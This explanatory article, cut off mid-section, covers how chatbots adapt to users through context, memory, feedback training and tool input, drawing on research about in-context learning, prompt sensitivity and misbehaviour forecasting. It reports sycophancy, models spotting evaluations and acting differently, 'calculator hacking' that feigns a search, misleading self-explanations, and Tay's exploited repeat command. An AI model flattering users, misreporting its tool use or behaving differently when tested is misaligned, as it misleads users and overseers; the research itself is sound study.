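# How generative AI tools adapt to their users in ways people may not understand or want

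## What does it mean for a chatbot to adapt to its user?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write responses to what people type. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. These chatbots adapt, meaning that their output changes with what a user or other software has given them. Adaptation lets one program help with a tax form and then with a bedtime story, but it can also bias the program's advice towards the person asking.

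In an invented example, two brothers, Tom and Daniel, fall out because Daniel missed their mother's seventieth birthday dinner. Tom tells a chatbot that his brother skipped the dinner for work, hasn't apologised and has always put himself first. Daniel tells the same chatbot that he couldn't get out of a shift and that his brother has sent him angry messages ever since. Both ask what to do. The chatbot sympathises with Tom and suggests telling Daniel plainly that he owes their mother an apology. It reassures Daniel that he had a real obligation and suggests leaving Tom alone until he calms down. Each response looks sensible by itself, but together they would probably prolong the quarrel.

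Some of this difference is appropriate, because the brothers supplied different facts (the shift, the angry messages) that any adviser should use. But "has always put himself first" is a complaint that adds nothing about the dinner, so Tom has more reason to worry if that phrase changed the advice. A single pair of responses isn't enough to tell which words changed the advice, or whether any did. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message sent twice can produce two different responses. To show that a chatbot has adapted to a phrase, a tester has to send the message many times with the phrase and many times without it, then compare the two sets of responses.

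### What changes and what stays fixed

A language model consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers that training sets, often many billions of them. To write a response, the model breaks the text in front of it into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through a long calculation that uses the weights, and arrives at a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In symbols, the model draws each token from

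$$p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid c)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the *context*, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next words. Ordinary conversation changes $c$ and leaves $\theta$ alone.

The context usually contains more than the user can see. A developer can put instructions, called a *system prompt*, ahead of the user's messages. An airline might use one to limit its chatbot to discussing bookings. The context can also include stored notes about the user, documents, and web search results.

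The weights get their values in stages. After the first stage, the model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. *Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model on examples of good responses, then typically has people or other software score the responses it produces. Training uses these scores as a *reward signal* to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training also gives the model its default *persona*, the character it presents, which is normally a helpful assistant.

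Tom's complaint doesn't alter the weights, but they determine how it affects the response. If the developer had rewarded even-handedness more heavily, the chatbot would have reacted less to the same words. The user is therefore not solely responsible for the tilt.

### Four routes

Something can influence a chatbot's output only through the model's context or its weights. In practice this happens in four ways, three of which use the context.

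The most familiar way a chatbot adapts to its user is through the current conversation. Everything the user and the chatbot have written becomes part of the context, which shapes the next response. A user can show the model three examples of a format and get a fourth, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The effect lasts until the user starts a new conversation. It can end sooner, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and many applications drop or condense the oldest part of a very long exchange.

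Some chatbots also adapt across conversations by keeping a *memory profile*, a set of notes about the user that the software adds to the context of later conversations. Suppose the software saves a note that Tom is in conflict with his brother. When Tom later asks for help planning a family holiday, the chatbot suggests putting the brothers in separate cottages. Only a few lines of text in a database have changed, not the model's weights. Those lines remain until Tom or the company deletes or rewrites them.

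Later training on user feedback, by contrast, changes the model's weights. Companies collect thumbs-up ratings, choices between two drafts and sometimes whole conversations, and use them to train the next version. The changes affect everyone who uses that version, including people who have never rated anything, and last until the company retrains or replaces the model. If many users reward agreement, a user who prefers to be contradicted also gets a more agreeable model. OpenAI had a problem of this kind in 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users.

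Finally, text can enter the context from tools or the web, such as when the chatbot runs a search, opens a page or reads an email. This text can steer the response much as a user's message would, though the user didn't write it and may never see it. Its direct influence ends when it leaves the context, but its consequences may last longer, particularly when the model is working as an *agent*, which means that it acts through tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. For example, the agent may already have sent an email based on the text.

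The routes can also affect one another. A sentence on a web page can enter a conversation, be saved in a stored note and influence responses weeks later. To check roughly where a slant comes from, a user can turn off memory and web access, then ask again in neutral words in several new conversations. If the slant disappears, it probably came from the context. If it remains, the weights or the system prompt are the more likely cause.

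### Not understood and not wanted

People complain about adaptation either because they don't know that it is happening or what caused it, or because they know about it and dislike it. These two reasons are easy to confuse. The cases in this table are invented.

| | The user wants the adaptation | The user does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **The user understands it** | A user asks for shorter responses and gets them. | A novelist knows that the chatbot praises every draft, and has to discount the praise each time. |
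| **The user does not understand it** | An accountant gets an explanation of mortgages at just the right level, without knowing that a stored note records her profession. | Daniel takes the chatbot's support for a neutral judgement, when his own wording produced much of it. |

The novelist's problem is called *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or praising them when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. Another explanation would not help the novelist, who needs a chatbot that behaves differently. The accountant, by contrast, is happy with the response and lacks only the explanation, though it might change her mind, since she may not like a company keeping notes on her.

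Neither distinction in the table is sharp. Understanding comes in degrees, and a user may know that wording matters but be unable to predict which words will. What a user wants can change, so Daniel may enjoy the reassurance on the evening he gets it and regret it later. Tom also has a stake in what the chatbot tells Daniel, but nobody asked him what he wanted.

### Older accounts of interaction and adaptability

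Computer scientists argued about machines that respond to their surroundings long before language models existed. Wegner (1997), a computer scientist, claimed that interaction is more powerful than any algorithm. He started from the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1930s model of computation, which works through the symbols on its tape one step at a time and accepts no outside input while it computes. Wegner added input and output during the run and called the result an interaction machine. A bank account program is a simple example, because the balance it reports depends on deposits and withdrawals that it does not control.

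Wegner illustrates a machine that only echoes with a person who knows no chess but plays two masters at once, relaying each master's moves to the other. This person can win half the games, because each master is really facing the other's expertise. A chatbot is far more complex than an echo machine. Still, when Tom reads a fluent account of his own grievance, he is in something like the position of one of those masters, except that some of what he reads came from him.

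Wegner then argued formally that no specification can cover everything an interaction machine might do, because its input can continue without end and no list can contain every infinite sequence of symbols. Developers can often prove that a system does the right thing in a given use, but they generally can't prove that it never does the wrong thing. Wegner advised specifying particular uses and checking results while the system is running.

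Other computer scientists disputed the larger claim. A Turing machine can simulate an interactive system step by step, so interaction doesn't make any new function computable. That objection seems right, but the practical point still holds. A chatbot's context is finite, so the argument from infinite sequences doesn't strictly apply to it. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{5000}$ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens each, and no developer will test more than a tiny fraction of them.

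Philosophers of information approached the matter by asking what makes something an agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed three criteria:

- *Interactivity* is responding to a stimulus with a change of state.
- *Autonomy* is the ability to change state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability* is the ability to change the "transition rules" by which the state changes.

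They added that whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the features an observer has chosen to look at.

The condition matters a good deal for chatbots. An engineer can treat the context as the state and the weights as the transition rules. At that level a conversation is interactivity and nothing more, and adaptability arrives only when the company retrains the model. A user sees only messages. If the chatbot starts answering differently in March because of a note it stored in February, then as far as the user can tell its rules have changed. Both descriptions are correct, which may be why users and engineers disagree so readily about whether a chatbot has "learned" something. (Adaptation in the everyday sense, any change in output that the input causes, covers both.)

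The criteria may be too easy to meet as a test of agency. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that the tentacles of an octopus also meet them, and denies that existing AI systems are agents in the way that humans and other organisms are. Floridi and Sanders deliberately set aside the question of mental states, and researchers can study how a chatbot's output depends on its input without settling that question.

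### Tay: learned or repeated?

The best-known early case of a chatbot adapting in public is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the slang of a teenage girl, and Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 95,000 tweets, some praising Hitler or abusing feminists, and Microsoft suspended the account.

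Most people concluded that Twitter users had taught Tay to be racist. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described Tay as an experiment in real-time machine learning, and Snopes (2016) took the episode as proof that the bot could learn. Microsoft encouraged this reading in its first statement, which said that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and reflected the interactions some people were having with it.

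The tweets only partly support that story. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) endorses it in the headline, but the reporter searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies. A user could make Tay say anything by telling it to "repeat after me". This copying is the most basic form of adaptation through the current conversation, close to Wegner's echo machine, and it requires no learning.

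Tay posted other tweets without the command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) presents this as learned behaviour. According to the article, users of the message board 4chan organised a campaign to flood Tay with abuse, exploited its built-in repeat function, and taught it language that it later used unprompted.

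In *TayAndYou*, written at the time of the incident, Smerity blames the data Microsoft used before launch. Smerity argues that many of the tweets that drew the most attention were almost exact repeats of older text, and that one apparently witty reply duplicated a response from a month earlier, before Tay was online. Smerity thinks it entirely possible that Tay learned nothing from its conversations, but acknowledges that this is partly guesswork because Microsoft gave no details of the model.

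None of these accounts measures how much Tay learned from its users, and none traces an unprompted tweet back to something a user had taught it that day. There is strong evidence that Tay repeated things on request, but the evidence that it learned is mostly Microsoft's description of its own product, plus a few odd tweets that bad training data would explain equally well. The Verge also found Tay calling feminism a "cult" and, within the same 15 hours, declaring its love for feminism. That looks more like a program drawing on a mix of texts than one that had adopted its users' views. Microsoft could have cleared this up but didn't. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), it apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but it did not explain what the vulnerability was, as Lee reported for the BBC in *Tay*.

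This uncertainty affects the lesson people draw from Tay. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) treat Tay as "learning software", which they define as software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Developers of ordinary software can trace an error to its cause because the code is fixed at release. Developers of learning software can't, they argue, and so owe the public extra care, including close monitoring from the first day. If Smerity is right, Tay may not have been learning software.

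The weights of today's chatbots, like the code of ordinary software, stay fixed while people use them. But developers usually can't trace a bad response to a particular cause in those weights, so the argument for extra care with systems that learn from their users applies to chatbots too.

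## Why does responding to input make a model both capable and hard to predict?

A language model can pick up a format, a naming scheme or an invented vocabulary in the middle of a conversation without any change to its weights. Researchers have several competing explanations, most of which imply that the model uses small details of its context as clues to what should come next. This helps a great deal when those details matter, but it makes the model hard to predict when irrelevant details affect its output.

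### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before 2020, a company that wanted software to sort complaints from compliments usually took a language model and trained it further on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested a cheaper method on OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. They kept the weights fixed and put the examples in the *prompt*, the text the model continues. They gave GPT-3 an instruction alone, then with one example, then with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

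On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 got 64.3% of the answers right with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. An example about one fact doesn't give the answer to a question about another, so the examples probably helped by showing GPT-3 what sort of answer to give. Larger models often gained more from examples than smaller ones.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks or recognising tasks it had met in training. One way to find out is to test models on a task that no training text could contain. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave three models of 3 to 4 billion weights a list of sentences with meaningless labels. A complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter was labelled "bar", and a remark about a lovely evening with friends was labelled "foo". After a dozen such lines, the models labelled a new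 complaint "bar", a link they must have learned from the prompt. But they could already tell a complaint from a compliment, so the task also relied on recognising a familiar distinction.

### Continuing a pattern

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design in which the calculation for each token can draw on the tokens before it through components called attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and copies information mostly from the tokens with the highest weights. Even a small model may have a thousand heads.

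*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern. If a story has mentioned "Captain Varga" once and the word "Captain" appears again, the pair makes the model more likely to predict "Varga" next.

1. The first head has already copied into each token a record of the token before it. "Varga" therefore carries the information that it followed "Captain".
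2. The second head, the *induction head*, searches for a token that followed "Captain" earlier, and finds "Varga".
3. The induction head copies "Varga" forward, which makes it more likely to be the next word.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so they work for Captain Varga even if the name never appeared in the model's training data. Olsson and colleagues also found heads that match words with similar meanings, some of which could help translate a sentence word by word. They suggested that these looser induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in large models.

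The researchers examined 34 transformers at many points during training. The models' ability to use earlier text improved abruptly during a short period early in training, the same period in which induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching off the heads also weakened the ability. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

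Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models of up to 7 billion weights and reached a different conclusion. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output represents the task as a whole (for instance, "give the French for this word"). Many heads do some of both, so they disabled the induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models above a billion weights, this reduced accuracy only about as much as disabling heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing induction heads greatly reduced accuracy.

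Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th, whereas Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks defined by examples. When Yin and Steinhardt tried both measures, induction heads mattered more for Olsson and colleagues' measure in all but the smallest models, and function-vector heads mattered more for task accuracy. They also found that some function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

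Gao and Gao's experiment connects the two ideas. In their models, about twenty heads write a sentence's class (complaint or compliment) into the label that follows it. When a new sentence arrives, about ninety heads in later layers find labels stored with the same class and copy them. These heads work like induction heads, but match a kind of sentence instead of a particular word. About two dozen other heads make the most recent label less likely, and disabling them leaves the model biased towards that label.

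Even this account is incomplete, because only about 60% of the effect of changing a sentence's class passes through the ninety copying heads. Components other than attention heads also matter. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small models and found that switching off a different component in the same layer as the main induction head harmed copying at least as much as switching off the head itself. And sorting sentences into two classes is far simpler than advising two brothers about a missed birthday dinner. Nobody has traced a whole conversation like that through a model's components, so researchers need a higher-level theory to describe one.

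### Working out what kind of text this is

The best-known theory of this sort starts from the variety of the training text. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer whether the document is a recipe, a court judgment or a quarrel on a forum. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model handles a prompt in the same way. A prompt might state that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then break off after "Marie Curie was". The examples suggest a text that gives people's nationalities, so "Polish" becomes the likely continuation.

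In symbols, with $c$ for the context and $k$ for a possible kind of text:

$$p(\text{next words} \mid c) = \sum_k p(\text{next words} \mid k, c)\; p(k \mid c)$$

Each kind of text makes its own prediction, and the model adds up the predictions after weighting each by how probable that kind is, given the context. Bayes' rule supplies those weights:

$$p(k \mid c) \propto p(c \mid k)\; p(k)$$

A model gives more weight to a kind of text if that kind was already common and if the words in the context are likely to appear in it.

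An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a model's probabilities can shift. Suppose a user is chatting with an assistant in a slightly theatrical way, and the model gives a 10% probability to this being a drama about a lovesick machine and 90% to it being an ordinary conversation with an assistant. The odds of the drama start at 1 to 9. Each line the user then types is four times as likely in the drama as in the ordinary conversation, so each line multiplies those odds by four. Suppose also that the machine in the drama has a 50% chance of declaring its love in the next response, and the ordinary assistant has a 1% chance.

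| User lines | Odds on the drama | Probability of the drama | Probability of a declaration of love |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 6% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 16% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 32% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% | 44% |

No single line turns the conversation into a drama, and the user may never have asked for one. But somewhere around the second line, a drama becomes the more probable reading, and the assistant may seem to the user to have become someone else.

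Now suppose the user is a programmer. Most Python programmers would call a variable `customer_name`, but this programmer's project uses `customerName`. The model starts with a 10% probability that the project follows the rarer style, and each line of the user's code is four times as likely if it does. After three lines the probability is 88%, and the model will probably write `invoiceTotal` without being told to. The programmer is pleased because the new code matches the rest of the project.

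The model does the same arithmetic in both cases. If a developer made it slower to draw conclusions from context in general, that would prevent some unwanted dramas, but programmers would have to correct more variable names. To prevent the dramas without adding corrections, the developer has to change how the model treats those particular kinds of text, for example by making the drama less probable at the start.

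### How far the theory fits real models

Real models follow this pattern quite closely, though each new piece of evidence counts for less than the one before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked models of 7 to 9 billion weights whether they would make certain statements, answering yes or no. Beforehand they filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist or someone who thinks life has no meaning. As the number of exchanges grew, the probability of an answer that matched the persona rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. A short formula describes the curve:

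$$\log \frac{p(k \mid c)}{1 - p(k \mid c)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of exchanges, $b$ reflects how probable the persona was at the start, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the effect of further exchanges declines. The lovesick machine is the special case in which $\alpha$ is zero and every exchange counts equally.

If every line counts equally, cutting the drama's starting probability from 10% to 1% means that it passes 50% at the fourth line instead of the second. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 (an invented value), the same cut means that it passes 50% at the eleventh line instead of the third. Post-training that makes a persona less probable at the start can therefore protect an ordinary conversation for much longer than the equal-weight calculation suggests, although enough evidence will still overcome that protection.

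The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in conditions that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Those conditions differed in how strongly the researchers had also altered the model's internal activity, which corresponds to changing $b$ in the formula. But the predictions are for averages over many questions, and Bigelow and colleagues say the formula fits averages better than raw data.

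More support comes from small transformers trained from scratch on tasks for which researchers can calculate the ideal answer. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used several such tasks, including one about drawing coloured balls from urns. A model can work out which of its training urns the balls came from, or it can count the colours so far and assume that the urn could hold any mix of colours. Models tended to use the first strategy when they had trained on only a few urns and the second when they had trained on many. A Bayesian formula that mixed the two strategies predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly, without using their weights. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) likewise found that transformers with 2 to 3 million weights can carry out Bayesian updates when the problem is well defined.

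The main evidence against the theory comes from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which tested a property that any Bayesian reasoner must have. Suppose a model has read the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and has to predict the next one. It could predict at once, or first invent results for several more patients and then predict. The invented results add no information, so over many repetitions the average prediction should be the same either way. In experiments on simple artificial data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the property held over short sequences, but predictions drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

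All four models are now old, but the result still matters for chatbots because a chatbot's own words become part of the context and serve as evidence for what comes next. If the model writes one lovesick line by chance, another becomes more likely. If a perfect Bayesian reasoner continued its own text, such accidents would cancel out on average. Falck and colleagues' result suggests that they may not cancel out in real models, in which case a long text could drift without anyone steering it.

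The original proof doesn't settle the matter either. Xie and colleagues assumed that training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes, that the model has learned this mixture exactly, and that the task in the prompt is one of those processes. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, this does not prove the result for ordinary prompts. There are also rival accounts. In one, described in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), the model's calculation imitates the small corrections that training would make to the weights, without changing the weights.

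The Bayesian account is therefore best treated as a good summary of how models behave on average. It doesn't establish what goes on inside them, and it may be wrong about long texts, but it helps explain why wording has such large effects.

### Small changes in wording

If everything in the context is a clue to the kind of text, spacing, capital letters and choice of synonyms are clues too. A person reading an exam question ignores whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Answer", but the choice may affect a model's response because the two may have tended to appear in different places in its training text.

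Sclar and colleagues (2023) measured this by changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, separators and capitals. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), some models' accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between examples.

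Paraphrases have a similar effect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2024 test of 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million instances, in which rewording the instructions changed both the scores and the ranking of the models. A buyer who picks the top-ranked model may have picked the one that best suited the tester's phrasing.

Newer models have only partly overcome this problem. *Prompt Design at Scale* cites a comparison in which GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, but still sensitive. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that later models rarely need carefully chosen examples, but that their behaviour can still depend on phrasing, the order of turns, the requested output format and the tools available.

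Two experiments from 2026 show how large the effect can still be, at least in some models. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how often models chose an answer that the prompt had endorsed. In a test in Twi, a language of Ghana, Qwen3-8B chose the endorsed answer 70.8% of the time with one wording of the prompt and 4.2% with a paraphrase. The test had only 48 items, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large. A tester who tried only one wording would have reached a very different conclusion about the model's suggestibility depending on which one they used.

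*When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to choose and rank twenty genes from the same experimental data, using two prompts that meant nearly the same thing. For some models, the two lists had very few genes in common, even though repeating either prompt gave almost the same list every time. Getting the same answer to a repeated question therefore shows only that the answer is stable for that wording.

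Some of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of scoring. If a program accepts only "B" as correct and the model writes "The answer is the second option", a change of format looks like a loss of ability. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) found that rigid methods of extracting answers can inflate apparent sensitivity. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) cites this finding and avoids the problem by running the programs that models write instead of matching their text. Scoring probably accounts for part of the largest swings in older tests. It is a less convincing explanation for the gene lists, where the models named different genes.

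More evidence in the context can reduce the effect. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* cites 2024 work in which models became much less sensitive to the order of examples when the prompt contained hundreds of them. The Bayesian account predicts something similar, since many good clues can outweigh an accidental one. But most people type only a sentence or two, which may not give the model enough good clues for this to happen.

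### The same request twice

Even identical requests can produce different responses. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly each token is chosen. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the response should be the same every time.

A model can give different outputs when the same prompt is repeated, even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at that setting produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama3.1-8b. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new response.

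At temperature zero, the variation comes mainly from the hardware. Graphics processors do many sums in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary with how busy the system is. Computers round each intermediate result, so a different order gives a very slightly different total. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on token probabilities was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Responses are therefore most likely to diverge where no token is clearly the most probable. A changed token becomes part of the context, so everything after it may change too.

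This matters most when a user asks for a judgement. If Tom asks a chatbot whether he should demand an apology from Daniel, and it is almost equally likely to say yes or no, he may get a firm yes on Monday and a firm no on Tuesday. Neither answer would necessarily show that the other was almost as likely.

Overall performance can stay steady while individual outputs vary. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements three times. GPT-5 succeeded about 96% of the time in every run. For 33 of the requirements, it produced the same number of valid test cases each time, though the test cases themselves sometimes differed.

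### Why testing leaves gaps

A developer has to choose which contexts to test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes problems with the usual choices. Sets of test prompts may leave out whole types of use. Testers also tend to pick difficult or hostile prompts on purpose, so the failure rate in a test is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary users.

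A test is also a context, and a model may respond to clues that it is being tested, such as exam-style questions and odd file names. Williams and colleagues asked copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each kind of traditional test as tests, and only 5.4% of the real ones. GPT-5.2 also reasoned explicitly about being evaluated far more often in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, than in ordinary use. A model that behaves well in such a test may therefore be adapting to the test.

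Testing can miss rare failures that still occur when a model is widely used. If something goes badly wrong in one conversation out of 10 million, a test of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a single case. If the developer sees no failures in a million conversations, they can rule out, by the usual statistical standard, only rates above roughly 3 in a million. A service that handles 100 million conversations could therefore still produce about 300 failures.

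In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to forecast rare harmful responses beyond the queries they tested. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a harmful response, even when that probability was tiny. The highest probabilities rose in a regular pattern as they added queries, so they could extend the trend to up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods with the same aim. Such forecasts depend on future queries resembling the tested ones, and a developer can learn from them to expect a failure without learning which conversation will cause it.

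### Asking the model why

A user who finds a response puzzling can ask the chatbot to explain it. Daniel, for example, might ask whether his wording influenced the advice. The model produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text, by continuing the context, which now contains the advice and Daniel's question. That process doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes the calculation that produced the advice.

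Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that there is little reason to expect faithful explanations from models, because they have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. According to the paper, models can give coherent but misleading reasons, sometimes because a user would like them. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision it is supposed to explain.

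*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests the weaker claim that explanations contain real information about a model's criteria. If they do, they should help an observer predict what the model does with other inputs. The observers were other language models, which made predictions with and without the explanations. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best of them, they corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them.

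That result makes it unlikely that self-explanations are mere invention, but two-thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong even in the best case. Explanations were more faithful in larger models within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend with size among proprietary models, which include the ones most people use.

Training can make a model's explanations of its own answers more faithful. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used a separate method to identify which words had influenced a model's classifications, then trained the model to name such words. There were signs that the gain in faithfulness carried over to tasks outside the training. It is uncertain how much weight any of these results deserve, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on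 indirect measures, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

Daniel can treat the chatbot's explanation as a hint, but asking again in neutral words would give him better evidence.

### Forecasting the average

A single response is hard to predict, but the share of responses that will go wrong in a particular way is often fairly predictable. Williams and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an existing model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. Another model counted how often the new responses showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers compared these predicted rates with the rates in actual use. The study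 drew on about 1.3 million conversations.

Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates (on a logarithmic scale) and were usually within a factor of two to five of them. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between their simulation and the real service. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

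Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 categories. It was more useful when rates had changed, coming closer than the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had moved by a factor of at least 1.5. The simple forecast's performance is encouraging for the general question, since assuming no change can work well only if average rates are fairly stable.

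People outside a company can make rougher forecasts of the same kind. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

A developer with results like these can reasonably promise an approximate failure rate. For example, it could say that in conversations like last month's, about 10 responses in 100,000 will mislead the user about a tool, though the true figure might be several times higher or lower. It could later publish the real figure. But it can't promise a particular user that the next response will be sound, or that something never seen in testing will never happen.

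A low average can also hide a high risk for some people. Suppose that in one conversation in a thousand, 5% of responses go badly wrong, and that all other conversations are harmless. The overall rate is 5 in 100,000, but the rate for users in the risky kind of conversation is a thousand times higher. Because a model's behaviour depends on its context, risks will often be concentrated in certain kinds of conversation. A developer could partly address this by publishing a separate rate for each kind, provided it knows which kinds to separate.

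The forecasts have two further limits that matter for adaptation. First, they cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought to count. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 partly because of a similar gap. Second, each simulation replaces a single response, so it may miss changes that build up as the user and the model react to each other. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

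Rates of misbehaviour also change after a model's release. In the ChatGPT data, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next, apparently in part because OpenAI had changed the system prompt and other settings. A developer that promises a rate would have to check it again after every such change.

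## What does a chatbot infer and remember about the person using it?

A message contains clues about the person who wrote it. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, although the user never said they lived in France. If the user had mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing, the model would have assumed they lived in Japan.

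Models learn to infer things about a writer during training because this helps them predict the next words, which is also why they learn to recognise kinds of text. Post-training can strengthen this tendency, because responses that suit the people scoring them tend to get higher scores.

The model makes its guesses about the user again each time it reads the conversation, but a memory feature saves notes that remain after the conversation ends. Users can delete these notes, but they can't delete the guesses in the same way because those aren't stored as entries.

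### Reading and changing a guess

As a model processes text, it computes *activations*, long lists of numbers that differ for every token. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early chatbot model from Meta.

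1. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a particular trait, such as a college education.
2. They gave each conversation to the Llama model, added the opening of a sentence about the user's education, and recorded the activations at its last token.
3. They trained the probe to tell from those activations which trait the user had.

The probe's calculation is short:

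$$P(\text{college}) = \sigma(w \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is a list of 5,120 activations, and $w$ is a list of 5,120 numbers learned in training. The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching number in $w$, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 2 becomes 88%, and a total of −2 becomes 12%. On conversations that the researchers kept out of training, the best probes were 94% to 98% accurate, depending on the trait.

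A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the user, but the model may not use that information. To find out, Chen and colleagues changed the activations and watched the responses. They added a multiple of a second list, $v$, which points towards a trait such as high socioeconomic status:

$$h' = h + N v$$

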